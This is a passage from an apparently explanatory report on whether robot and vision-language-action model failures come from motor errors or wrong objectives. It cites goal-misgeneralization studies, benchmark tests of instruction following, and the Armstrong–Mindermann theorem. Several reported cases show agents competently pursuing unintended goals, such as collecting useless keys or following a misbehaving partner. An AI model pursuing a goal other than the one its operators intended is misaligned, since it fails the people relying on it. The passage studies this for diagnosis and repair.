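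Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the agents kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. An objective can therefore be wrong to varying degrees, and the error can come from a stage of training that the engineers consider finished. Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze and gave each agent a single training run, so different features may dominate in robots.

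### Why the robot must be capable of the right goal

A robot that fails at one thing has always done something else, and an observer can nearly always describe that something else as its goal. Shah and colleagues' definition is meant to prevent this. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting:

1. the system has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal;
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
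3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, meaning that one can view it as performing some other task well.

Researchers illustrated the difference between losing a skill and learning the wrong goal with a simulated agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. It had lost its skill, so this was not goal misgeneralization. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties. It could still navigate, and its inputs included the penalties, but it had learned to follow its partner.

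The first condition matters most for robots. Suppose an arm is too short to reach the left-hand rack and always puts mugs neatly in the right-hand one. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that a system act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward, so this arm could count as having a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because the arm could not have done what the person wanted. Their answer is more useful to an engineer, since changing the training data would not help the arm reach the left-hand rack. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also includes robust capability in its formal definition.

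Sometimes the condition is easy to meet. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, gave OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" in a simulated scene. The model carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts and stalled in the other 25. Standing still would have obeyed the instruction, so lack of skill cannot explain the 95 failures. Srivastava and Aqlan call this goal misgeneralization, but poor language grounding could also explain it, since none of the instructions used to fine-tune the model for these tasks contained a negation.

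Establishing what a network is capable of is usually much harder. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training it from scratch. They apply this to a toy assistant that books flights using three weights, for cost, stops and night travel. The assistant has wrongly learned to prefer expensive night flights, but anyone can change the three weights, so it is clearly capable of choosing cheap daytime ones. Even here, they call the question of what counts as quick tuning "thorny".

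A VLA has no such numbers to change. Suppose engineers train it on 50 new demonstrations, and it then uses the left-hand rack. The demonstrations may have taught it to reach the rack, or it may already have been able to and only needed redirecting. The definition sets no limit on how much tuning counts as "quick", so we can't use it to tell which happened.

Another approach is to measure the parts of a skill separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates a system's capabilities in controlled tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow. In the mug example, an engineer could remove the right-hand rack and see whether the robot can fill the left-hand one. If it can, and it still chooses the right-hand rack when both are present, a wrong goal becomes a better explanation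 than a short reach, though the robot might still be confusing the two racks.

### Motor errors that the reward produces

An execution error and a wrong objective can also be two links in the same chain. Suppose a designer gives a robot 10 points for each mug it delivers and subtracts a penalty for every newton of grip force, to save energy. Gripping with 5 newtons holds the mug 60% of the time, and gripping with 10 newtons holds it 95% of the time. The average scores are then:

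| Penalty per newton | Grip of 5 newtons | Grip of 10 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 6 − 1 = 5 | 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 |
| 1 point | 6 − 5 = 1 | 9.5 − 10 = −0.5 |

Training favours the firm grip under the smaller penalty and the weak grip under the larger one. With the weak grip, the robot drops 4 mugs in 10. Each drop is a real motor error, and looks like one on video, but the misspecified objective caused it. The robot can grip harder, but the weak grip scores higher under its reward function.

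An engineer who sees only the drops might fit rubber pads to the fingers. That could help for a while, but if the robot keeps training with the same penalty, it may loosen its grip again to reduce force. Lowering the penalty below 0.7 points per newton, the value at which the two grips score the same, would remove the cause.

Whether the penalty is an error depends on what the designer wanted. If the robot also handles thin glasses, the designer may have accepted some dropped mugs to avoid crushing anything. Hadshar notes a similar ambiguity in language models that produce falsehoods. One can blame either a training objective that rewards likely text instead of true text or a lack of ability, and the choice is a matter of judgement.

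A wrong goal can also make a capable system look inept. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. An onlooker would see a character stuck in a corner and suspect poor navigation, but the problem was the goal it had learned, which was to collect keys. A theorem discussed later shows that behaviour alone cannot generally separate an agent's goals from its competence.

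### Policies with no written objective

For a VLA trained purely by imitation, the demonstrations and their instructions have to serve as the specified objective. That objective is misspecified if the demonstrators put mugs in the wrong rack. If they used the correct rack but the robot learned to head for the sink, the robot mislearned the objective.

This division is less clear than it is for the coin. The coin's reward function applies wherever the coin lies, but demonstrations from one kitchen don't specify what the robot should do after someone moves the sink. One could blame the robot for learning the wrong rule or the demonstrators for leaving the rule ambiguous. Reward functions can be ambiguous too. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, which was wrong if its designers cared about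 shape but not if they cared about colour.

A more basic objection is that such a policy has no objective to get wrong. It maps images to movements, and "it was heading for the sink" is a description that an onlooker adds. Rajcic and Søgaard defend this view for AI systems of all kinds. They argue that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model of goals fits a system, and that observers cannot settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. Looking inside the system may not help either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not identify a network's task from its weights.

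That last result is weak evidence about robots, because the classifier was given the network's raw weights and not its activity during a task. Srivastava and Aqlan studied activity by altering OpenVLA's internal signals for the instruction at an early layer, and the robot carried out a different task in 12 of 18 attempts. Something inside that network seems to work like a goal, though they studied only one model in one simulated scene.

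The main reply to the objection defines an objective by how behaviour would change if the situation were different. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so blocking water is not its goal. A mouse, by contrast, will start going left if it learns that the cheese has moved from the right to the left.

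Taken strictly, this definition excludes these robots. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a policy no longer adapts after training, and they count it as an agent only together with the process that trained it. In their example, a thermostat behaves as before when someone converts its heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

A finished policy can still respond to what its cameras show, however, and that is enough for a more modest test. Suppose every demonstration put the mug in the left-hand rack, which was also the rack nearest the sink. Three policies that behave identically in that kitchen come apart when someone rearranges it:

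| Change to the kitchen | Policy that heads for the left-hand rack | Policy that heads for the rack nearest the sink | Policy that repeats one movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left-hand rack | Left-hand rack | Left-hand rack |
| Sink moved next to the right-hand rack | Left-hand rack | Right-hand rack | Left-hand rack |
| Sink and both racks moved back 30 centimetres | Left-hand rack, in its new place | Left-hand rack, in its new place | Bare counter where the rack used to be |

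"Heading for the sink" is then a prediction that could fail, rather than only an observer's interpretation. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a test of this kind, which placed one object in front of a VLA and asked for a different one. The robot's grasping was "almost unconditional", which suggests it had learned to pick up whatever was there.

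Such tests have limits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Real robots don't meet these assumptions. The tests also don't answer Rajcic and Søgaard's point about fineness, because some pair of goals will always lead to the same actions in every kitchen anyone has tried. An engineer can often accept this, since a difference between goals matters for a repair only if the robot will meet a situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

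The objection correctly describes only the third policy in the table. That policy puts the mug down at the same spot no matter what moves, so it makes little sense to ask which goal it has. When it leaves a mug on the bare counter, it has neither pursued a wrong objective nor made an error in executing a right one.

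## Misunderstood instructions in robots trained end to end

Most VLAs adjust their movements to what their cameras show, so it makes sense to ask what those movements are aimed at. That is especially hard to tell in a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action competently but on the wrong object. For example, a person asks for the bowl and the robot picks up the mug beside it. The robot may have linked the word "bowl" to the mug. It may link the word to bowls in general but fail to find this one, perhaps because it looks like the mug on camera. Or it may have learned to pick up the mug in this kitchen regardless of the instruction, because every demonstration recorded there showed someone picking up the mug.

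The explanations predict different behaviour when an engineer changes one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Ask for the spoon instead | Give no instruction | Take the mug away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot misread "bowl" | Fetches the spoon | Shows no preference for the mug | Still doesn't reliably fetch the bowl |
| The robot couldn't find the bowl | Fetches the spoon | Shows no preference for the mug | Fetches the bowl more often |
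| The robot does the kitchen's usual task | Picks up the mug | Picks up the mug | Fetches the bowl more often, or reaches for the spot where the mug stood |

In a counterfactual-instruction test, the tester keeps a scene from training, asks for something else the robot could do there, and records which object it goes for. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built 50 such tasks, called LIBERO-CF, from the scenes of the LIBERO benchmark. They counted a trial as grounded if the gripper touched the requested object, even if the robot then dropped it, so that they would not mistake clumsiness for misunderstanding.

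### Robots that follow the scene

All three VLAs that Fang and colleagues tested mostly did the task they had learned in each scene instead of the one requested. On average, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the usual one in 65.6%. It completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the usual task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, touched the requested object in only 4.7% of trials.

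Fang and colleagues also deleted the instructions from LIBERO's original tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without ever giving it an instruction. The table shows success rates without instructions in LIBERO's four groups of tasks. With instructions, π0.5, π0, OpenVLA-OFT and a normally trained copy of Lian and colleagues' model succeeded between 85% and 99% of the time in every group.

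| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction deleted | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5, instruction deleted | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0, instruction deleted | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| Lian and colleagues' model, trained without instructions | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long groups, each scene goes with a single task. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, and a robot that always did the same one of them would score 10%. Lian and colleagues express the difference as a limit on what a network can learn from the words:

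$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The conditional entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction $\ell$ that remains after seeing the scene $v$. The conditional mutual information $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ is how much the instruction adds to what the scene reveals about the action $a$. If every scene has only one instruction, both are zero, and a network can imitate the demonstrations perfectly without using the words. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, the uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and the network needs the words to imitate well. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds a related weakness in large robot datasets. They combine smaller collections that each vary little but differ greatly from one another, so a scene's appearance can indicate which tasks belong to it.

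On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, Lian and colleagues' vision-only model succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the version with language. The vision-only model never received instructions, so its score shows how well a network could do from the scenes alone, not whether a particular VLA ignores its instructions. π0 and π0.5 learned from the same LIBERO demonstrations, yet π0 did far worse than π0.5 when the instructions were left empty. Even this doesn't prove that π0 reads instructions properly, because an empty instruction is unusual input and could disrupt the network in other ways.

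Replacing words is therefore more informative than deleting them. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the object names in LIBERO's Object tasks with random nouns. π0.5 still completed the original task 96.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% under the real instruction. When they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success fell to 64.9%. So the instruction did affect the network's behavior, but the object's name hardly mattered in these scenes.

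Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials, and the maps are also consistent with the robot doing its usual task. With no instruction, most grasps fell around the usual object, and with a new instruction they spread over both objects. When the researchers removed the usual object from the scene, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. This is weaker evidence, because a robot that had confused the two objects would also improve.

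The same behaviour occurs on physical robots. In six real scenes, Jiang and colleagues asked for a visible object within reach that was not the usual target. π0.5 went for the usual object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. GR00T N1.7 went for the usual object in 94.2% of trials and the requested one in 4.2%.

### Words that trigger a memorized movement

A robot can respond to every word and still go to the wrong object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows this in a simulated coffee-making task in which the robot must grasp one of two objects. The instruction identifies the object by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, "red" was paired with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was at the top.

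GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly in 100% of trials with "top" and "bottom" but only 5% with "red" and "blue". A robot that couldn't distinguish the colours, or that ignored the words, would have been right about half the time on average. This robot was wrong 95% of the time for both colours, so it must have responded to the words consistently but incorrectly. Motor error is unlikely because the robot had practised all the movements in training. The researchers had frozen the parts of GR00T-N1.6 that process pictures and language, so the link between "red" and "down" probably formed in the parts that turn their output into movement.

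Another model in the same test, Being-H0.5, tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction. It was right 100% of the time for "top" and 95% for "red", but only 30% for "bottom" and 45% for "blue".

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the two habits a scene shortcut and an instruction shortcut, and introduces a test to separate them. Suppose the soup was always on the left in demonstrations of fetching soup, and the butter was always on the right in demonstrations of fetching butter. The tester sets up the soup scene, with the butter at the back, and asks for the butter. A robot using the scene shortcut will go left, where the soup is. A robot using the instruction shortcut has memorized a place for the word "butter" and will go right, where something else now stands. Only a robot that finds the butter will go to the back.

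Zhang and colleagues ran five scenes of this kind and recorded where the gripper first closed:

| Model | Trials | Place of the scene's usual target | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
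| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The gripper closed first on the requested object in only 2 of 1,000 trials. But the wording of the instruction mostly determined where three of the six models moved, while the scene determined where the other three moved.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 went for the scene's usual object in 86.5% of simulated trials. The layout of the tasks may explain part of the difference. The target in this group of LIBERO tasks is always in one of two positions, so the requested object's place in training is often the same as that of the scene's usual target. A robot that goes there could be following either shortcut. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the two places differ.

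A robot using the instruction shortcut still adjusts to where objects are, rather than blindly replaying a recorded movement. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found that π0.5 followed a target after they moved it 10 centimetres. In nine other trials, they swapped the target with another object and then shifted the objects slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went for the object now in the target's usual place. Of 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions, 69% ended in a familiar behaviour, such as the usual task or another task from training, and only 4% ended in incoherent movement.

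Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network. The part of π0.5 that produces movement can receive the instruction directly from the words or through the image, after the network has combined the two. The researchers blocked each route in turn, in 200 trials in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Excluding ambiguous cases, the unaltered robot reached the requested object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. Blocking the direct route also raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81, in a count that included ambiguous cases.

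π0.5 can therefore find the moved object to some extent, but a memorized response to the same words often overrides this. π0 is different, since neither cut made it reach the moved object on the strict count. The two robots usually go to the same wrong place, but only π0.5 seems to have a usable link between the name and the object.

### Counting language failures and physical failures

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, compared π0.5 with a VLA that they trained in two stages. The part that produces movement first learned from pictures and actions alone, and then they added the instructions. They argue that once the network has learned what it can from the scene, training can reduce the remaining error by using the instructions.

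Each robot received two tasks in a single instruction, such as storing a tea bag in a box and closing the box, then putting a pepper on a plate. Both robots had completed each task more than 80% of the time when given it separately.

| Outcome of 20 trials | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed both tasks | 0 | 13 |
| Did the wrong task or switched at the wrong time | 12 | 2 |
| Made an error about the requested target within a task | 8 | 4 |
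| Failed physically | 0 | 1 |

In all of its failed trials, π0.5 did not follow the language instruction. Each trial has only one label, so a language failure can hide a later execution error in the same trial. The sample is also small, at 20 trials per robot.

In simulated pick-and-place tasks, Xu and colleagues scored whether the robot followed the instruction separately from whether it completed the task. With familiar objects, π0.5 followed the instruction in 98% of trials and succeeded in 84%. With new objects in new surroundings, it followed the instruction in 62% and succeeded in 50%. If every success involved the right object, failures to follow the instruction rose from 2 to 38 per 100 trials, while failures after choosing the right object stayed about the same, at 14 and 12.

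Still, some "language failures" in such a count are failures to recognise objects, not misread instructions. In real trials with cluttered tables, π0.5 sometimes mistook an eggplant for a grape when their colours were similar. The robot may have understood the word but failed to find the object.

### Whether a shortcut is a grounding error or a mislearned objective

One reason to call these failures grounding errors is that the words often affect where the robot goes. π0, for example, links "butter" to a place instead of to the butter. π0.5 has a partly working link to the right object, which researchers uncovered without new training. On this view, the robot's behaviour is still directed at fetching what the person named, and the error is in locating it.

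The demonstrations support the view that these failures come from a wrong objective. Chen and colleagues show that a policy that finds the named object in the scene and a policy that looks up a familiar movement for each instruction can fit the demonstrations equally well. The coin experiment had the same ambiguity, because the coin always lay beside the right-hand wall. The failures also appear to meet Shah and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralization, since the robots have the skills to reach the requested object but competently do something else.

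Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal signals, and these accurately identified the requested object even though the arm usually went elsewhere. But a classifier can recover the word "butter" from a network that has merely kept a copy of it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that the network can locate the butter in the picture. The classifiers' accuracy therefore doesn't show that the robot understood the request and pursued another goal.

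Much of the disagreement depends on how broadly one states the objective. If the objective is "fetch the butter", any grounding error gives the robot a wrong objective for that trial. If the objective is "do what the person asks", a robot that misreads "butter" has the right objective but makes an execution error.

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA had the wrong objective on either reading. In Zhang and colleagues' test, asking for a different object never changed where either model closed the gripper, so a faulty link between a word and a place cannot explain the failure, and "mislearned objective" describes it better. π0 went to where the requested object had been in training in 197 of 200 trials, so "grounding error" fits it better. In π0.5, a correct link competes with a faulty one, and neither label covers both. All these faults arise before the robot grips anything, so a better gripper would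 not help.

### Better links or different training data

If the robot links words to the wrong places, engineers need to strengthen the correct links. Zhang and colleagues did this in π0.5 by amplifying the route through the image and suppressing the direct route. When objects were swapped, this raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. The method helped with the soup and the butter but not with the barbecue sauce, because the network barely linked that name to the bottle in the picture, so there was no good link to amplify.

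If the robot follows the scene, one remedy is to make the instruction count for more. Fang and colleagues compute two movements, $a_\ell$ with the instruction and $a_\varnothing$ without it, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_\varnothing + \omega\,(a_\ell - a_\varnothing)$$

Suppose the hand would move 10 centimetres to the left without the instruction and 6 centimetres with it. If $\omega$ is 1.5, the hand moves only 4 centimetres to the left. With the same $\omega$, π0.5 touched the requested object in 40.5% of LIBERO-CF trials instead of 30.8%.

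This remedy can backfire when the instruction triggers the memorized movement. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a task in which the soup had moved, and π0.5 reached the soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21 without it. In most trials, the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been. Lian and colleagues' training method, which rewards actions from which the instruction can be inferred, had a similar drawback in Xu and colleagues' tests. On LIBERO's Spatial scenes, it succeeded in 48% of trials where the instruction named a different object, compared with 1% for π0.5. When objects swapped places but the instruction stayed the same, it succeeded in only 11%, compared with 20% for π0.5.

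Engineers can instead change the training data so that the robot can no longer infer the task from the scene alone. In experiments on a real robot, Fang and colleagues used 20 demonstrations of one usual task in each scene. They then tested π0.5 on four other tasks in those scenes, with 10 trials of each. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials when the training data included no demonstrations of these tasks, and in 22 when it included two demonstrations of each.

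Adding instructions to a scene doesn't necessarily remove the instruction shortcut. LIBERO's ten Goal tasks already share a scene, yet Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 often responded to a changed instruction there by performing another task from its training. They therefore added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements because the objects are in different places. They also changed the training procedure so that the network learned from matching pairs of these demonstrations together. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each model, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. In simulation, the new data accounted for most of the improvement on swapped objects.

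The camera image also has to contain enough information to determine which movement a scene requires. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored simulated scenes from front to back. The correct movement changed, but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, restored performance on those tasks.

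## Why watching the robot does not settle the cause

When a robot arm that should put a mug in the left-hand rack leaves it on the counter to the right, it may have slipped, or it may have learned to put mugs on the right. An engineer can calculate how much watching it try again would help to tell these apart by comparing two hypotheses. Under hypothesis E, the robot has the correct objective, but random slips land the mug on the right in 10% of attempts. Under hypothesis O, it has learned to prefer the right, and the mug lands there in 90% of attempts.

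The engineer starts out considering E nine times as likely as O, perhaps because slips are common and the demonstrations looked sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, multiplies these odds by the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under the two hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(O \mid \text{right})} = \frac{9}{1} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1$$

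One misplaced mug therefore makes the odds even, and a second makes them 9 to 1 for O. If the second mug lands in the rack instead, the odds return to 9 to 1 for E. A few more attempts will usually distinguish O from E if each slip is independent of the last. Slips caused by a worn finger pad are not independent, because a pad that made the first mug slip will probably affect the next one too.

Another hypothesis, M, is that the robot has the right objective but a miscalibrated arm that always aims 20 centimetres too far to the right. Under M, the mug lands on the right in 90% of attempts, which allows for a few stray results. M starts out as likely as O.

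| Mugs seen, all landing on the right | E: random slips | O: learned preference | M: miscalibrated arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

E soon becomes very unlikely, but O and M stay equally likely however many mugs the engineer watches. If the miscalibrated arm put every mug on the right instead of 90% of them, an unbroken run of mugs on the right would slowly favour M, by about 10 to 1 after 22 mugs. But this would only measure the robot's consistency, and a perfectly consistent preference would produce the same run.

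A cause is identifiable if the available observations are enough to single it out. Repetition cannot make O or M identifiable here, but an intervention can, by deliberately changing one part of the robot or its situation. If the engineer moves the rack 40 centimetres to the left, the miscalibrated arm should put the mug 20 centimetres to the right of the rack's new position, while a robot whose objective favours the right side of the counter should put it where it did before.

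### Systematic errors look like preferences

Unlike random errors, systematic errors favor the same choice every time, as a preference does. A robot that learns from people can mistake such errors for preferences if it uses Jeon and colleagues' formula for choices, which treats a person's mistakes as random. In the earlier case, a person guided a heavy arm to the right-hand rack because the left-hand one was out of reach. With the same numbers as in the peanut example, three such choices would raise the odds that the person prefers the right-hand rack from even to about 400 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that repeated mistakes mislead methods of this kind.

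Systematic errors do much less harm when the observer knows what they are. In a simulated grid in *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person always went around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, so an observer could not tell whether the smaller reward was worth anything to them. A short-sighted person went for the smaller reward whenever it had any value, and so revealed more about what they wanted. Similarly, engineers who know that a robot's arm lands 20 centimetres too far to the right can subtract the error and see where it was meant to land. This is harder when they have to work out both the error and the intended target from the same movements.

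### Any objective can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this difficulty remains even for an observer who knows everything about an agent's behaviour. They were writing about machines that try to infer what people want, but the argument applies to any agent. They treat a policy $\pi$ as the product of two parts. A reward function $R$ scores each action in each state, and a planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy:

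$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner $p$ contains all of the agent's skill and errors. In a robot, it would include perception, path planning, control and the gripper. An execution error is then a fault in $p$, and a wrong objective is a fault in $R$. The observer knows the agent's complete policy $\pi$, including what the agent would do in situations that have never come up, and wants to recover $p$ and $R$ from it.

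The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ for which $p(R) = \pi$. The proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So an observer can suppose that the robot's objective was to put the mug in the left-hand rack, leave it on the counter or break it on the floor. For each of these objectives, some set of errors leads to exactly the movements that the robot made.

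This is consistent with the test of moving the rack, which separated O from M because both hypotheses made fixed predictions. If the mug follows the rack, a defender of O can still propose that the robot's objective is to place the mug 20 centimetres to the right of the rack, wherever the rack stands. The theorem guarantees that some defence of this kind is always available, but not that it is plausible.

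Other ambiguities about reward functions are easier to deal with. Doubling every score changes neither the best behaviour nor the agent's preferences, so it does no harm. Testing an agent in enough different kitchens can narrow down its possible objectives if it acts optimally, but not if it may be making unknown systematic errors.

Acting on a guess can also lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that someone who knows only the behaviour has no safe course of action. Whatever that person does, there is a possible objective under which they lose at least half as much as they could by making the worst possible choice.

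### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and found three very simple explanations that fit any policy at all. Here is how each would account for the misplaced mug:

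| Planner and reward | What the agent wants | How it chooses | The misplaced mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\ 0)$ | Nothing: every action scores 0 | It carries out $\pi$ whatever the reward | The robot went through its movements and did not care where the mug ended up |
| $(p_g,\ R_\pi)$ | To do what $\pi$ does: 1 point for that action, 0 for any other | It takes the action with the highest immediate score | The robot wanted to leave the mug on the counter and made no errors |
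| $(-p_g,\ -R_\pi)$ | To avoid what $\pi$ does: −1 for that action, 0 for any other | It takes the action with the lowest immediate score | The robot wanted to do anything else and chose the worst action at every step |

These explanations are useless for diagnosis. An engineer who accepted the one in which the robot makes no errors would retrain a robot whose gripper had slipped. Yet a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. Applying $p$ to $R$ produces $\pi$, so any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate $\pi$ and cannot be much simpler than $\pi$. Each of the three consists of $\pi$ and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum possible complexity.

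The correct explanation, a planner $p$ with a reward function $R$, also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then $-p$ with $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ with $R$, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose the robot's objective is to put the mug in the left-hand rack, but its arm lands 20 centimetres off. The opposite explanation is that its objective is to keep the mug out of the rack, and it plans so badly that it nearly puts the mug in.

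Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct explanation of human behaviour is probably more complex than the three useless ones. It would have to specify the exact size of every bias, including how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. They present this step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if the behaviour came from it, just as the laws of physics are complicated but much shorter than a list of everything they explain.

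That reply is stronger for some robots than for people. In a modular robot, one planner serves thousands of tasks, each specified by a short goal statement. Describing the planner and the goals may well be the shortest way to describe what the robot does. But this would not rule out the opposite explanation, which is only a few symbols longer. A difference that small can also depend on the programming language used to measure it.

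### What the builder can see and the onlooker cannot

The theorem applies to observers who have only the robot's behaviour to go on. An onlooker in the kitchen has even less evidence, having seen a handful of attempts rather than the whole policy. The builder of a modular robot can also read the goal statement or reward function, inspect what each module produced, and change one part while keeping the rest the same.

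The builder can get around the theorem by changing one part and comparing the policies before and after. If the builder edits On(mug, left rack) to On(mug, right rack) and the arm goes somewhere else, the planner cannot be one that ignores its reward. If the mug now lands 20 centimetres to the right of the right-hand rack, the arm's error evidently persists when the goal changes. This kind of access has limits too. The sensors of a two-armed robot, discussed later, could not reveal a second cause of failure.

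Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show why looking inside helps. Alice has a very strong hand, but her opponent Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. These opposite objectives lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, an engineer could distinguish them by checking in her code whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean, so an engineer who reads On(mug, left rack) in a log also has to check that "left rack" refers to the correct rack.

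The coin experiment showed that reading a reward function cannot rule out a mislearned objective, and a VLA trained by imitation has no reward function. An owner who can only watch a robot running such a model is little better able than an onlooker to tell why it failed.

Researchers can try to recover some of the missing information from a network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, could cross a grid to a goal square one step at a time. The researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the right goal with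 a faulty map, which in a robot would be a perception error. But the model had only four possible moves, so some of the matches will have been luck. Altering the activity in single layers also did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether this map was guiding them.

The same model also showed signs of a wrong objective. When the researchers put a useless key in the maze, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who looked only at the success rate would probably not have noticed the moves towards the key.

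### What an assumption of competence buys

One way around the theorem is to assume that the agent is competent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much this assumption helps predict what an agent will do in a new situation. They assume the agent knows the effects of its actions in a familiar environment and always takes the action it expects to be best.

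In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and an observer has data on the results of both. The observer wants to predict which treatment the system would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Two internal models of the disease fit all the data but lead to opposite choices. The observer can exclude a treatment only if the other does better under every model that fits. On a scale from −1 to 1, the first treatment's expected advantage over the second could be as low as −0.4, and the second's over the first could be as low as −0.8, so the observer can exclude neither.

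These limits assume the system is pursuing the goal the observer measured. If its real goal agrees with the measured one at least 90% of the time when a patient does well, the limits fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, the limits fall to −1, and the system's past behaviour rules nothing out. Evidence that an agent is competent in several environments narrows the range again, so it helps to watch a robot in more than one kitchen.

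### How people tell clumsiness from bad aims

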